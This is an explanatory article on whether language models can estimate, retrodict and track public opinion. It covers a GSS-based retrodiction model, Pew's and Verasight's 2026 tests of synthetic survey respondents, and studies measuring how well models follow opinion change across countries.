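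The respondent embedding starts as 50 random numbers. Training adjusts them until they help predict the answers the person gave. Two people who answer alike, or whose opinions fit together in a similar way, end up with similar numbers. The model uses each person's party and ideology but leaves out age, race, education and income, because adding these four made little difference. Each survey year has its own period embedding, which also starts as random numbers.

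The model joins the three lists into one list of 150 numbers, $x_0$, and passes it through three "cross layers". Each computes

$$x_{l+1}=x_0\odot(W_l x_l+b_l)+x_l,$$

where $W_l$ and $b_l$ are numbers set in training and $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The multiplication allows one factor to change the effect of another. For example, being conservative may affect a person's answer about vaccine mandates more during a pandemic than before it. Three ordinary layers follow, and the final output is a number between 0 and 1, the probability $\hat p_{i,q,t}$ that person $i$ would give a positive answer to question $q$ in year $t$.

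To estimate public opinion, Kim and Lee average these probabilities over everyone in that year's survey, using the survey weights $w_i$:

$$\hat P_{q,t}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\hat p_{i,q,t}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose three respondents have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The weighted estimate is (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.30)/3 = 45%, compared with an unweighted average of 57%. A further correction adjusts the averages, which can otherwise be too high or too low, especially near 0% and 100%. One training run costs about $7 in rented computing.

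The sum includes only people whom NORC interviewed, so any retrodicted answer for 2021 leaves out the religious Americans whom that year's survey missed.

### Three tests of the model

Kim and Lee tested the model ten times, each time hiding a different tenth of the data, training on the rest and predicting the hidden part. To test predictions of missing answers, they hid individual answers at random. For retrodiction, they hid everyone's answers to a question in a particular year. For questions never asked, they hid all answers to a question in every year.

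The researchers measured the predictions for individuals by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gave a higher number to a randomly chosen positive answer in the hidden data than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the population estimates, they counted how many fell within a given number of percentage points of the real survey result.

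| Task | AUC | Within 3 points | Within 5 points | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing answers | 0.868 | 74.0% | 91.9% | 99.3% |
| Retrodiction | 0.862 | 50.6% | 73.6% | 94.6% |
| Questions never asked | 0.701 | 10.8% | 17.5% | 34.3% |

The model predicts missing answers well, but matrix factorization does nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.856. This older technique finds patterns in the table of answers without using the wording of the questions. Either method could make polls cheaper, because a pollster could ask each of a thousand people only ten of 20 questions and estimate the other answers.

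The gain is clearer for retrodiction, where the model scored 0.862 against 0.807 for matrix factorization. Other tables in the same paper give the model 0.829 and show matrix factorization further behind. The size of the language model hardly matters here, since RoBERTa-large, which is much smaller than Alpaca, reached 0.854. This suggests that most of the useful information comes from the survey answers rather than from Alpaca's pretraining.

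The estimates for questions never asked are too inaccurate for tracking opinion. Their correlation with the real percentages was about 0.68, and nearly two thirds were more than ten points off. The GSS also covers the subjects of these questions elsewhere, so a new subject could be harder. On the 2018 data, Kim and Lee's model correctly predicted 67% of individual answers to questions it had never seen. GPT-4o, a 2024 model without any survey training, got 64% right when the prompt gave only a person's background, and 70% when it also included their answers to the ten most closely related questions. Adding ten random answers instead barely helped, so a person's views on related issues are evidently more useful than a longer description of their background.

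The retrodicted percentages had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones, but this is weaker evidence about trends than it sounds. The correlation covers thousands of questions, including some that almost everyone agrees with and others that almost nobody does. A model that gave each question the same percentage every year could still score highly by getting the differences between questions right. The AUC has a similar weakness because it is based on pairs of positive and negative answers, which may come from different questions.

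### Same-sex marriage back to the 1970s

Same-sex marriage is Kim and Lee's best-known example. The GSS has asked whether "homosexual couples have the right to marry one another" only since 2008, apart from a slightly different version in 1988, 2004 and 2021. The legal and political fight was well under way by 2008, and researchers would like to know when opinion began to shift.

The model estimates support for same-sex marriage in a year such as 1976 from the other answers people gave that year. Among later respondents, views on same-sex marriage correlate closely with views on same-sex relations (0.63) and more loosely with views on premarital sex, abortion and legal cannabis (between 0.34 and 0.39). The model therefore gives a 1976 respondent who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations a fairly high probability of supporting same-sex marriage, and one who thought them always wrong a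 low probability. The estimate for 1976 is the weighted average of these probabilities. When Kim and Lee removed the most closely related questions from the training data, the AUC for same-sex marriage fell only slightly, so the prediction does not depend on one or two questions that ask nearly the same thing.

They then looked for outside evidence in the archive of the Roper Center, which holds more than 17,000 national surveys going back to 1935. They used software to find questions with similar wording and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether each pair measured the same opinion. This produced more than 40 polls on same-sex marriage, covering 16 years between 1992 and 2015. None were from the 1970s or 1980s, so there is no direct check on the earliest and most interesting part of the reconstructed trend.

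The comparison is also not very precise. On average, the model's estimates differed from the matched polls by 12 points, but the GSS's own results differed from such polls by 11.2 points, so the gap isn't necessarily due to errors in the model. The wording and answer options vary too much between surveys for this check to expose anything but large errors. For instance, if a poll offers only "yes" and "no", some people who would have told the GSS "neither" will say yes.

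The model also seems very sensitive to wording. The 1988 version of the marriage question says that couples "should have the right" to marry, while the later version says that they "have the right". When Kim and Lee had the model predict answers to both versions for the same people in the same years, predicted agreement averaged 28% with "should" and 37% without it. NORC never asked both versions in the same wave of the GSS, so nobody knows whether the real difference is close to nine points. Far fewer Americans supported same-sex marriage in 1988, and the model may have attributed some of the change in opinion over time to the wording.

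The 1970s estimates have a deeper problem, because the model learned how attitudes fit together from people who had heard years of argument about same-sex marriage. In 1976 someone could easily have thought that gay relationships were nobody else's business and still have found the idea of two men marrying absurd. The estimates are best read as what people in the 1970s would have said about same-sex marriage if they had connected it to their other opinions the way people did later.

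The model's estimate for busing has better support, though from only one poll. In the 1990s, the GSS stopped asking whether people favored busing Black and white children to schools in other districts. The model estimated that opinion had stayed about the same since then, and its estimate for 2019 was very close to the result of a Gallup poll that asked a closely matching question that year.

### Comparison with a simple regression

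A much simpler way to fill in a missing year is to draw a line through the percentages from the other years. Kim and Lee did this separately for each question, once with a straight line and once with a logistic curve, which can't go below 0% or above 100%. Neither method uses a language model or individual answers. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Hidden results | Kim and Lee's model | Straight line | Logistic curve |
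|---|---|---|---|
| All 8,858 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Questions whose answers vary most over time | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Three or more years from the nearest known result | 4.7 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Only one other year known | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The paper's main text gives the regression's overall error as 3.0 points, which would make the model slightly worse still by comparison. With either figure, the simple regression line is at least as good as the model for a question that the GSS has asked regularly. Kim and Lee accept this for steady trends but say their model has a clear advantage for volatile ones. The average errors don't support this claim, though the model's correlation with the real results is very slightly higher.

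The model does better on questions that the survey has rarely asked, or asked only long before or after the missing year. Retrodiction would be most useful for these questions, but the gain is modest. With only one known year, the regression can't estimate a slope and just repeats that year's figure, which amounts to assuming that nothing has changed. The model beats that assumption by less than one point on average. That average includes many questions on which opinion hardly moved. The gain may be larger for those on which it did, but Kim and Lee don't report that comparison.

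Rarely asked questions are also the hardest to check. An earlier version of the paper estimated that by 2018 roughly a quarter of Americans always or often refused to eat meat for moral or environmental reasons. The GSS had included this question only in 1994 and 1996. If a developer published such a trend as a smooth curve over five decades, readers could not tell that it rested on two years of survey data.

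### How much the model uses the date

Kim and Lee tested which information mattered by shuffling each kind of embedding in turn, so that, for example, the model treated an answer from 2018 as one from 1985. Shuffling the questions reduced the AUC for retrodiction from 0.857 to 0.509, close to guessing. Shuffling the respondents reduced it to 0.720, and shuffling the years reduced it only to 0.849.

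The model still takes change into account, because NORC interviews a new sample for each wave and each respondent's 50 numbers reflect the opinions of that year. The people interviewed in 2018 were more liberal about sex and family than those interviewed in 1988, and the model uses this to estimate what they would have said about marriage. The method can work well when the missing opinion changes along with others in the survey. If an opinion changes on its own, the other answers contain little information about that change.

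The model's AUC on the presidential approval question was 0.443, which is worse than guessing. Kim and Lee don't explain the figure, but a likely reason is that the link between ideology and approval reverses whenever the presidency passes to the other party. Liberals approve of Democratic presidents and disapprove of Republican ones, so a model that makes little use of the date will often predict approval backwards.

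The same dependence on other answers limits the model's use for forecasting. In Kim and Lee's "forecasting" test, the hidden year comes after all the other years with data for that question. The AUC was 0.852, almost as high as for gaps in the middle of a series (0.868), and the estimates for the population stayed accurate even eight or more years after the last known result. But the model had trained on the same people's answers to other questions in the hidden year. The test is therefore good evidence that the model can continue a series after a survey drops one question, as with busing, but not that it can forecast a year that nobody has surveyed, when it would have no respondents to average over.

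### Whose answers are harder to predict

The model predicts some people's answers better than others'. In the retrodiction test, the AUC was 0.836 for white respondents, 0.819 for Black respondents and 0.814 for those of other races. It was 0.845 for the richest fifth and 0.821 for the poorest. For people with graduate degrees it was 0.850, compared with 0.823 for those who hadn't finished high school. Independents were harder to predict than committed partisans, as they were for GPT-3, but the gap here was only about 0.01.

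Matrix factorization, which uses no text, shows much the same gaps, so biased training text is unlikely to be the main cause. Kim and Lee think that the answers of educated people and partisans are more closely related to one another, which makes each answer more useful for predicting the others. Black respondents also make up only about 14% of the data each year, so the model has fewer of their answers to learn from. The new model improved on matrix factorization's predictions by roughly the same amount for every group.

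The model also makes the members of most groups look more alike than they are. This need not distort a national average, but it could hide a split within a group, such as young Black Americans moving away from the views of their elders. About 80% of the people in the data are white, so good overall results mostly show that the model works for white people. Anyone publishing a trend for a particular group should therefore repeat the hidden-year test on that group alone.

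## Testing predictions against a new poll

Kim and Lee tested their model on existing survey results that they had hidden from it during training. To test whether a model can estimate current opinion, researchers need a poll whose results it can't have seen. This need became more pressing in 2026, when Dimock (2026) warned during the midterm campaign, in *Why 2026 is an unusually tricky year for polls*, that more and more published polls were entirely synthetic.

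### What makes a test fair

Old poll results are widely available on the web, so a model that reproduces one may only be repeating it. A fair test uses recent questions, preferably including some that nobody has asked before, and gives the model no access to a search engine. In December 2025 Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, invited pollsters and market researchers to send in questions. The company asked 2,000 American adults these questions and had a language model predict the same people's answers from their demographic traits. According to Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, the model failed to reproduce the pattern of human answers on both political and non-political questions.

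The comparison poll should be a probability survey taken at about the same time, since opt-in polls contain bogus answers and opinion can change between two dates. Even a good poll is inexact. In Pew's January 2026 survey, 8,512 panelists answered, 92% of those invited, and the margin of error was 1.4 points. But Pew Research Center (2026) discloses that the response rate was only 3% after accounting for people who had refused to join the panel or had left it. Error in the poll could explain a two-point gap between it and a model, but almost certainly not a ten-point gap.

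Researchers should compare every answer option, because a model can correctly predict how many people are on each side of an issue but misjudge how strongly they hold their views. In the January survey, Pew Research Center asked whether abortion should be legal. It then put the same question to synthetic respondents generated with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and it reports the results in full.

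| | Legal in all cases | Legal in most | Illegal in most | Illegal in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 23% | 37% | 28% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13% | 49% | 37% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16% | 32% | 49% | 4% |

If the answers are merged into "legal" and "illegal", Opus's prediction is two points off and GPT-5.1's is about 13 points off. But over the four original options, the average gap is 10.5 points for Opus and 10 for GPT-5.1, and their normalized distances from the real answers are about 0.08 and 0.09. Merging the answers hides the fact that Opus left out the 11% of Americans who want abortion illegal in all cases.

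Errors in different groups can also cancel out in the overall result. In Verasight's first test, synthetic samples came within about four points of the public's answers on frequently asked political questions. Subgroup errors averaged ten points and reached 30 for the smallest subgroups, according to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*.

An average error means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the result of the last known poll. On any question where a model's prediction is no closer to the new poll than that result was, the model adds nothing.

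### How Pew built its synthetic respondents

Pew published its own test, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), in September. It covers nearly 300 questions from three waves of the American Trends Panel, fielded in January, March and April 2026. Most are about political subjects such as Greenland, immigration enforcement and Iran, but some are about Americans' sleep and travel. The synthetic samples had 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 members, one for each real panelist in the comparison.

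Opus 4.6 answered for all of them. Besides the panelist's profile and 71 earlier survey variables, the prompt contained an "expert reflection", a short commentary on what the profile implied but didn't state. Pew Research Center had GPT-5.1 write it in the role of a social scientist. The main instructions, printed in Pew Research Center's *Appendix A* (2026), were to play a person with this profile, without an encyclopedic memory or unusual skill at mathematics. The person might know nothing about some topics, be wrong about others, or skip a question. The prompt also included reminders that people with the same profile may answer differently, and that the wording and order of questions affect human answers.

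The prompt didn't mention a search tool and gave the model no information about the events of 2026 beyond what the questions revealed.

Asking a model directly for percentages, as Saha and colleagues did, generally gives more accurate results than simulating individuals. Pew simulated individuals anyway to see which groups and questions the model got wrong, so its figures aren't the best a language model can do. Pew also tried out different configurations on the January wave, which could have inflated that wave's score, but the score for April, when it wasn't experimenting, was almost the same.

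### The size of the errors

The synthetic results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. The average error was 11.3 points in January, 14.7 in March (when most questions were about international affairs) and 11.2 in April. Pew Research Center reports that the error exceeded 15 points on 28% of the questions. Every large subgroup had an average error of about 12 points or more, as this selection from Pew shows.

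| Group | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 |
| Republicans and Republican leaners | 16.1 |
| Democrats and Democratic leaners | 13.6 |
| Black adults | 15.1 |
| Hispanic adults | 13.9 |
| Asian adults | 13.5 |
| White adults | 12.5 |
| High school education or less | 13.6 |
| College graduates | 11.9 |

Figures from human respondents are less precise for small groups, which adds to their measured error. This can't explain the result for Republicans, who make up a large part of the sample.

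Some of the errors look like stereotypes. Among Hispanic adults, 42% of real respondents and 97% of synthetic ones said they were at least somewhat likely to follow the soccer World Cup. For everyone else, the model was off by only three points. It also predicted that 72% of Hispanic adults would call it extremely important for schools to teach Spanish, but only 32% did. Each profile contained dozens of other facts, but on these questions the model's answers seem to have depended mostly on ethnicity.

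### An old poll against a new model

Donald Trump's approval rating allows a direct comparison with the last known poll, a Pew Research Center survey from the fall of 2025 that put it at 40%. The table shows the result of repeating that figure as the prediction, with each error in brackets. All the percentages come from Pew.

| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, real approval | 37% | 34% |
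| Synthetic respondents | 46% (9) | 46% (12) |
| Fall 2025 poll repeated | 40% (3) | 40% (6) |
| Republicans, real approval | 72% | 69% |
| Synthetic Republicans | 88% (16) | 88% (19) |
| Fall 2025 poll repeated | 78% (6) | 78% (9) |

The old poll was closer than the synthetic estimate every time. In April a pollster could also have repeated the January figure and missed by only three points. The synthetic estimate was close to the 47% that Pew had measured in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. For Democrats it was within three points on both dates, but their views had hardly changed. Most of the real decline came from Republicans, and the model missed it. The profiles dated from 2025 and the prompt contained no news, so little in the input could have changed the estimate between January and April.

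Two polls three months apart are weak evidence of how accurately the model predicts change in general. Approval is also only one question, though it has an unusually long published record. Pew had asked more than 120 of the study's questions at least once before, and the average error on those was also 12 points, regardless of how much opinion had changed. So a published history didn't help much. Comparing the model's predictions with the last known results on all of these questions would be a stronger test than approval alone.

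### Masks, Iran and data centers

An accurate model would be especially useful on new issues, where there may be no earlier poll to repeat. In the winter of 2025–26, Americans were arguing about immigration officers who covered their faces to hide their identities. Pew found that 38% of Americans considered this acceptable, compared with 17% of synthetic respondents. Among Republicans, the figures were 67% and 35%. The model overestimated the share who thought it acceptable to film the officers, predicting 86% when the poll found 74%.

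The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on February 28, 2026. In April, 36% of Americans approved of the US strikes, but the model's synthetic estimate was 48%. The model matched Democratic approval exactly, at 9%, but put Republican approval at 93% when it was 67%. It wasn't consistently more accurate for Democrats. It estimated that 94% of them expected the conflict to leave the Iranian people worse off, when 56% did.

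Synthetic Republicans were too supportive of Trump on Iran but too critical of his administration's officers on masks. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every estimate would therefore make some of them worse.

Pew asked people how much they had heard about data centers. Among real respondents, 25% said "a lot", 49% "a little" and 26% "nothing at all". Among synthetic respondents, 94% chose "a little" and 3% chose each of the other answers. Scoring the answers from 0 to 2 would still give about the right national average, because the model moved nearly everyone to the middle answer.

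Missing news can't explain all of these errors, because the model also did badly on sleep, which current events hardly affect. It predicted that 69% of Americans slept five or six hours a night, but only 39% said they did.

### Answers that are too much alike

Real surveys nearly always find some disagreement, but Pew Research Center's synthetic respondents were often close to unanimous. In Pew's examples, 98% of them thought China benefited more than the United States from their trade, compared with 42% of real adults. All of them said China's influence had been growing, compared with 62% of the public. Synthetic partisans also agreed with one another too much. The model predicted that 86% of Democrats would say it was bad for the country that some people have a billion dollars, but only 45% did. It predicted that 95% of Republicans would view Israel favorably, but only 58% did.

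Rare answers often disappeared from the synthetic results. On 47% of the questions, at least one option got no synthetic respondents, which never happened in the three human surveys. This is a serious fault in a tracking system, because new opinions usually start as minority views. An opinion could grow from 2% to 8% of the public without appearing in the synthetic results.

Synthetic respondents also showed doubt and ignorance too rarely. Pew Research Center found that on opinion questions with a "not sure" option, people chose it 16% of the time and synthetic respondents 4%. On 13 questions of fact, people answered correctly about half the time and synthetic respondents about 80%. For instance, 98% of synthetic respondents answered correctly that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of adults. When the model didn't give the right answer, it almost always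 chose "not sure" instead of a wrong one, so the results didn't reflect common misconceptions.

Part of the cause may be that a model tends to give each profile its most likely answer. Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile oppose a policy and 40% support it. A model that answers for them one at a time and always picks the more likely answer will produce a result of 100% opposed, which is 40 points too high, even though it may contain accurate information about the group. Telling the model that similar people can differ was evidently not enough to prevent this.

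Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* summarizes a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues, which found that synthetic answers varied far less than those of real participants in the American National Election Studies. The study also found that the same prompt gave different results over three months. A tracking system could mistake such a difference for a change in public opinion.

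### Two models, two publics

When Pew repeated the January survey with GPT-5.1, the average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Opus. The two models did best on almost entirely different questions.

The real poll found that 69% of Americans were dissatisfied with how things were going in the country. Opus predicted 70% and GPT-5.1 predicted 100%. GPT-5.1 was closer on whether there are clear solutions to the country's big problems, missing by one point while Opus was 31 points too low. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 65% strongly approved of him in January, compared with predictions of 46% from Opus and 88% from GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's answers generally fell nearer the ends of the scale than Opus's, so someone comparing the two simulated polls could mistake a change of model for the public's views becoming more extreme.

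Only Opus made large errors on the approval and mask questions. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists both among the questions that at least one model answered with an average error of five points or less. Opus missed them by more than that, so GPT-5.1 must have been within five points. This makes the method look less hopeless on current issues but harder to use, because nobody could have known before the human poll came in that GPT-5.1, the less accurate model overall, would do better on two of the most prominent questions.

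Pew has a stake in the outcome because its work depends on surveying people. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is*, sets out Pew's policy of not using AI to create synthetic opinion. Pew also acknowledges that newer models and better methods could reduce the error.

### Fourteen Senate races

Verasight, which has a more direct commercial interest in human surveys, tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, on the midterm elections of November 2026. It built 1,000 personas for each of 14 states with competitive Senate races, using a population table adjusted to the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. It then extracted each persona's probability of voting for each party from the model. Verasight froze these forecasts five weeks before the election, so neither the company nor the model had access to the results.

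| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large misses extra weight. The results use preliminary returns. The polls were clearly more accurate on the margins, but a difference of one winner in 14 races means very little.

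Most of the gap comes from the lean toward Republicans. The squared error splits into two parts,

$$\text{RMSE}^2=\text{lean}^2+\text{spread}^2,$$

where the spread measures how much the errors vary between states. For the synthetic forecasts, the spread is $\sqrt{8.3^2-5.7^2}$, or about 6.0 points, and for the polls it is about 5.1. So the model did nearly as well as the polls at telling the states apart, and did worse mainly because it was too favorable to Republicans everywhere.

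The 2024 data may be partly responsible. Pew Research Center suggests that real polls understated Democratic gains in 2026 partly because pollsters often weight their samples by past vote, which can make a new election look too much like the last one. Verasight's personas could have had the same problem.

Verasight also compared its subgroup estimates with those of the CNN Voter Poll. The model usually got the direction of the differences right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made them too small. It was least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Pew, by contrast, found that synthetic Democrats and Republicans were too far apart. A model that relies too heavily on party could make both errors, because it would exaggerate the differences between parties and miss what makes younger and older members of the same party disagree.

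### Why some tests come out better

Firms that sell synthetic respondents report much smaller errors. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* gives an average error of 3.3 points over 30 studies, compared with five or six for ordinary opt-in panels. Its digital twins gave Trump 49.2% and Kamala Harris 49.1% in the 2024 election, each within 0.7 points of the actual result. But StatSocial compared its estimates with published benchmarks. The answers may have been available to the model or to the people who built the system, so the test can't separate good prediction from memory.

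Accuracy also depends on the question. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, Verasight) tested a system called THESEUS that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Newer models and live news didn't help, and raising the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

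Many of the published error figures are not comparable. StatSocial's error was 0.7 points on each candidate's share, but because the two errors went in opposite directions, its error in the margin was 1.4 points. Verasight's 8.3-point error in the two-party margin is likewise about four points on each party's share. Pew's error was much larger, at 12 points, but it was an average over hundreds of questions, most of them much less familiar than a vote between two parties.

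Some studies measure how often a synthetic respondent gives the same answer as the person it imitates. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites an earlier project with over 2,000 digital twins, which matched their originals 72% of the time. This was 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again, so that rate was about 82%. A model can match individuals this often and still misjudge the population. If 72% of a population hold some view and a model assigns it to everyone, the model is right about 72% of individuals but overstates the view's share by 28 points.

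Predicting elections accurately is also weak evidence that a system can measure opinions that officials never count. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes forecasting an election result from measuring what people think now. A forecaster can use past results, incumbency or anything else that predicts the count, without interviewing anyone. A buyer who wants a system for measuring opinion should choose some questions the vendor hasn't seen, get its predictions in writing, and then pay for a small probability survey that asks them.

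## Testing whether predictions change when the public does

Comparing a model with one new poll measures its accuracy at one date, but doesn't show whether its estimates change when opinion does. In Pew's trial, the synthetic estimate of Trump's approval stayed at 46% while the real figure fell. To measure how accurately a model tracks change, researchers need survey results for the same question and population from at least two dates, and a model estimate for each date.

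### Measuring size and direction

In the invented population from the earlier example, agreement with a statement fell from 50% to 30% over ten years, a normalized distance of 0.20. Suppose two models estimate the population's answers for both years.

| | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Distance from that year's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, earlier year | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Survey, later year | 30% | 30% | 40% | |
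| Model A, earlier year | 44% | 30% | 26% | 0.06 |
| Model A, later year | 35% | 30% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Model B, both years | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.10 |

Model A's two estimates differ by 0.09, which is 45% of the actual change of 0.20. Model B captured none of the change, yet both its estimates are within 0.10 of the survey, which most people would call good. Both models would therefore pass a test at either date alone.

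If $G$ is the survey's response distribution and $P$ the model's, the share of the change that the model captures is

$$r=\frac{W(P_{\text{old}},P_{\text{new}})}{W(G_{\text{old}},G_{\text{new}})}.$$

This ratio says nothing about direction. If Model A's two estimates were the other way round, with agreement rising from 35% to 44%, it would still score 45%. Saha and colleagues therefore also compute the change in the cumulative share at each answer option, once for the survey ($g$) and once for the model ($p$), and compare the two lists by their cosine similarity:

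$$\cos(g,p)=\frac{g\cdot p}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means the model's estimates moved in the same direction as public opinion, 0 means the two movements were unrelated, and −1 means they were opposite. Model A scores 1, and would score −1 if its estimates were swapped.

A fair test also includes questions on which opinion did not change. A model that always predicts more tolerance in later years will appear accurate where tolerance grew, but will wrongly predict growth where it did not.

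Checking only whether the model picks the most common answer for each year can miss large changes in opinion. In the Bangladeshi surveys on army rule, "very bad" fell from 70.1% to 38.9% but remained the most common answer, so this test would show no change. Counting from the "very good" end, the cumulative shares rose from 1.0%, 6.8% and 29.9% to 13.1%, 39.0% and 61.2%. The average difference is 25 points, so the distance is about 0.25, larger than nearly all the changes in the data. The test can also exaggerate small changes. When surveys asked Americans how much conflict there was between the unemployed and people with jobs, the most common answer switched from "not very strong" in 1987 to "strong" in 1992, but the distance was only 0.024.

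### Ten thousand pairs of surveys

ChronoCulture, published in October 2026, uses 408 questions from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, a group of national surveys that return to each topic about once a decade. Saha and colleagues paired an older and a newer result for each question in each country, giving 10,360 pairs from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. They asked six models for the response distribution in both years of each pair. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, both from 2024, to GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, both from 2026.

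A model may fail such a test because it has little information about the country, rather than because it is bad at tracking change. To separate the two problems, the researchers first asked each question without a year. For each model, they then dropped the quarter of country-question combinations where its answer was furthest from every available survey. This left about 7,770 pairs per model.

The table gives the range across the six models. The last two columns leave out pairs for which a model gave identical estimates for both years.

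| Real change in opinion | Both estimates within 0.10 of the survey | Identical estimates for both years | Median share of change captured | Median cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.10 | 44–66% | 16–56% | 0.60–0.95 | 0.21–0.50 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 23–37% | 12–46% | 0.38–0.50 | 0.71–0.88 |
| 0.20 or more | 10–20% | 10–33% | 0.26–0.40 | 0.84–0.92 |

The models evidently get the direction of large changes right much more often than the size. When opinion moved by 0.20 or more and a model's estimates moved at all, the estimates usually moved in the right direction, but only about a third as far as opinion did. The high shares in the top row are misleading because the cosines there are 0.21 to 0.50, which means much of that movement had little to do with changes in public opinion. If the identical estimates are included, the median share is no higher than 0.46 for any model in any row.

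In 80 to 87% of the pairs of survey years between which opinion had changed by more than 0.03, both of a model's estimates were closer to the same year's survey. Each estimate was closest to its own year's survey in only 9 to 15% of pairs. When both estimates were closer to the same survey, it was the older one about as often as the newer one, so the models weren't simply reproducing older opinions. For most questions, a model gave roughly the same estimate for both years, and the year it fit better varied from question to question.

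A useful baseline is to ask the model without specifying a year and use its answer for both dates. For changes between 0.03 and 0.10, this put 48 to 68% of pairs within 0.10 of both surveys, slightly better than asking about each year separately. It failed on every change above 0.20, because one estimate can't be within 0.10 of two distributions that are more than 0.20 apart. The 10 to 20% success rate in the bottom row is therefore evidence that the models hold some information about how opinion changed, although their answers rarely reflect it.

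Telling a model the year barely helped on average. It improved 20 to 44% of the estimates and made a similar share worse. When public opinion had changed by a very large amount, naming the older year brought every model's estimate closer to the survey, by about 0.03, but naming the newer year still had almost no effect.

The models also predicted change in 30 to 36% of the pairs where opinion had stayed stable, with their two estimates differing by more than 0.03. Part of the variation in any such test comes from the surveys, since two random samples of 500 people from an unchanged population typically differ by about 0.016. Saha and colleagues set the 0.03 threshold with this in mind.

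The wording of the instructions can have a larger effect. Llama-3.3-70B's estimates hardly changed when the researchers repeated the same prompts, but they moved by 0.06 to 0.07 on average when the researchers reworded the instructions, for instance to describe a nationally representative survey. Many real changes over a decade or more are smaller. A developer who revises the prompt between two readings can therefore create a false trend, just as a pollster can by rewording a question.

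### Family life, politics and region

How well the models followed change depended on the topic. When opinion changed by 0.10 or more, both estimates were within 0.10 of the surveys for 40% of pairs about the family, but only 17% of pairs about democracy and political engagement. Democracy was one of the easiest topics when opinion was stable, with 71% of pairs accurate at both dates, so a snapshot test would not have revealed the problem.

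The models predicted the right direction for 94% of the large changes on family questions, but for 45 to 52% of those on democracy, social inequality and work, which is about the same as chance. This is probably because attitudes to family life have changed in the same direction in many countries, so a model can do well by assuming that attitudes become more liberal over time. Views of government depend more on what a particular government has done, and no general rule predicts them.

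Regional differences also appeared only when opinion changed. In the World Values Survey data, accuracy for stable opinions was 71 to 73% in Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. For large changes, it was 35% in Western countries and 16% in both the Middle East and North Africa and South and Southeast Asia. In sub-Saharan Africa, the models got even the direction of change right only 43% of the time. The gap was much smaller in the other survey program, which has little data from Africa or the Middle East. On this evidence, a developer can't infer from good results in Canada that a model will detect a change in Morocco. Llama-3.3-70B gave the same estimate of Moroccans' confidence in religious institutions for two different years, although the real answers had shifted substantially between them.

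### How far countries move on the cultural map

Answers to a single question can fluctuate, so in September 2026 Daryani and colleagues looked at how whole countries moved on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map, created by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, places each country according to how its people answered ten World Values Survey questions.

One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A country is near the traditional end if its people say that God is very important in their lives, want children to learn obedience, take great pride in their nationality and think abortion is never justifiable. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression. People near the survival end put order and stable prices ahead of free speech and a say in government, and tend to distrust others and reject homosexuality. The researchers put every answer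 on a common scale and averaged the answers for each axis, using the same calculation for surveys and models. This gives each country a position in each survey year, so a change in its values is a movement with a length and a direction.

They tested four models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.8) on 40 countries that took part in at least three waves between 1999 and 2023. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models placed it close to its latest surveyed position. The average error ranged from 0.15 (Gemini) to 0.24 (Qwen), on a map where the average country is 0.40 from the center. The error was smallest for Iran, at 0.09, and largest for Thailand, at 0.40. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were also among the five worst, although there is plenty of text online in their languages.

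The models did less well at predicting movement. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, the median share of the real distance captured was 0.68 for Qwen, 0.58 for GPT, 0.56 for Gemini and 0.45 for Claude. Over all 36 countries that had moved noticeably, the shares were higher, from 0.61 to 0.90, but those figures are harder to interpret. A country that moves away and then returns ends up near its starting point, so a model that predicted little movement may seem to have covered the right distance.

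The predicted movement was within 90 degrees of the real one for 83 to 92% of those 36 countries, and within 45 degrees for 50 to 69%. But nearly all the countries moved toward secular and self-expression values, so a model that moved every country that way would score well without using any information about individual countries. There are signs of this tendency in the four countries that hardly changed (Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus). They moved by a median of 0.097, while the models moved them by 0.113 to 0.170, although four countries are too few to prove much.

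### Timing and reversals

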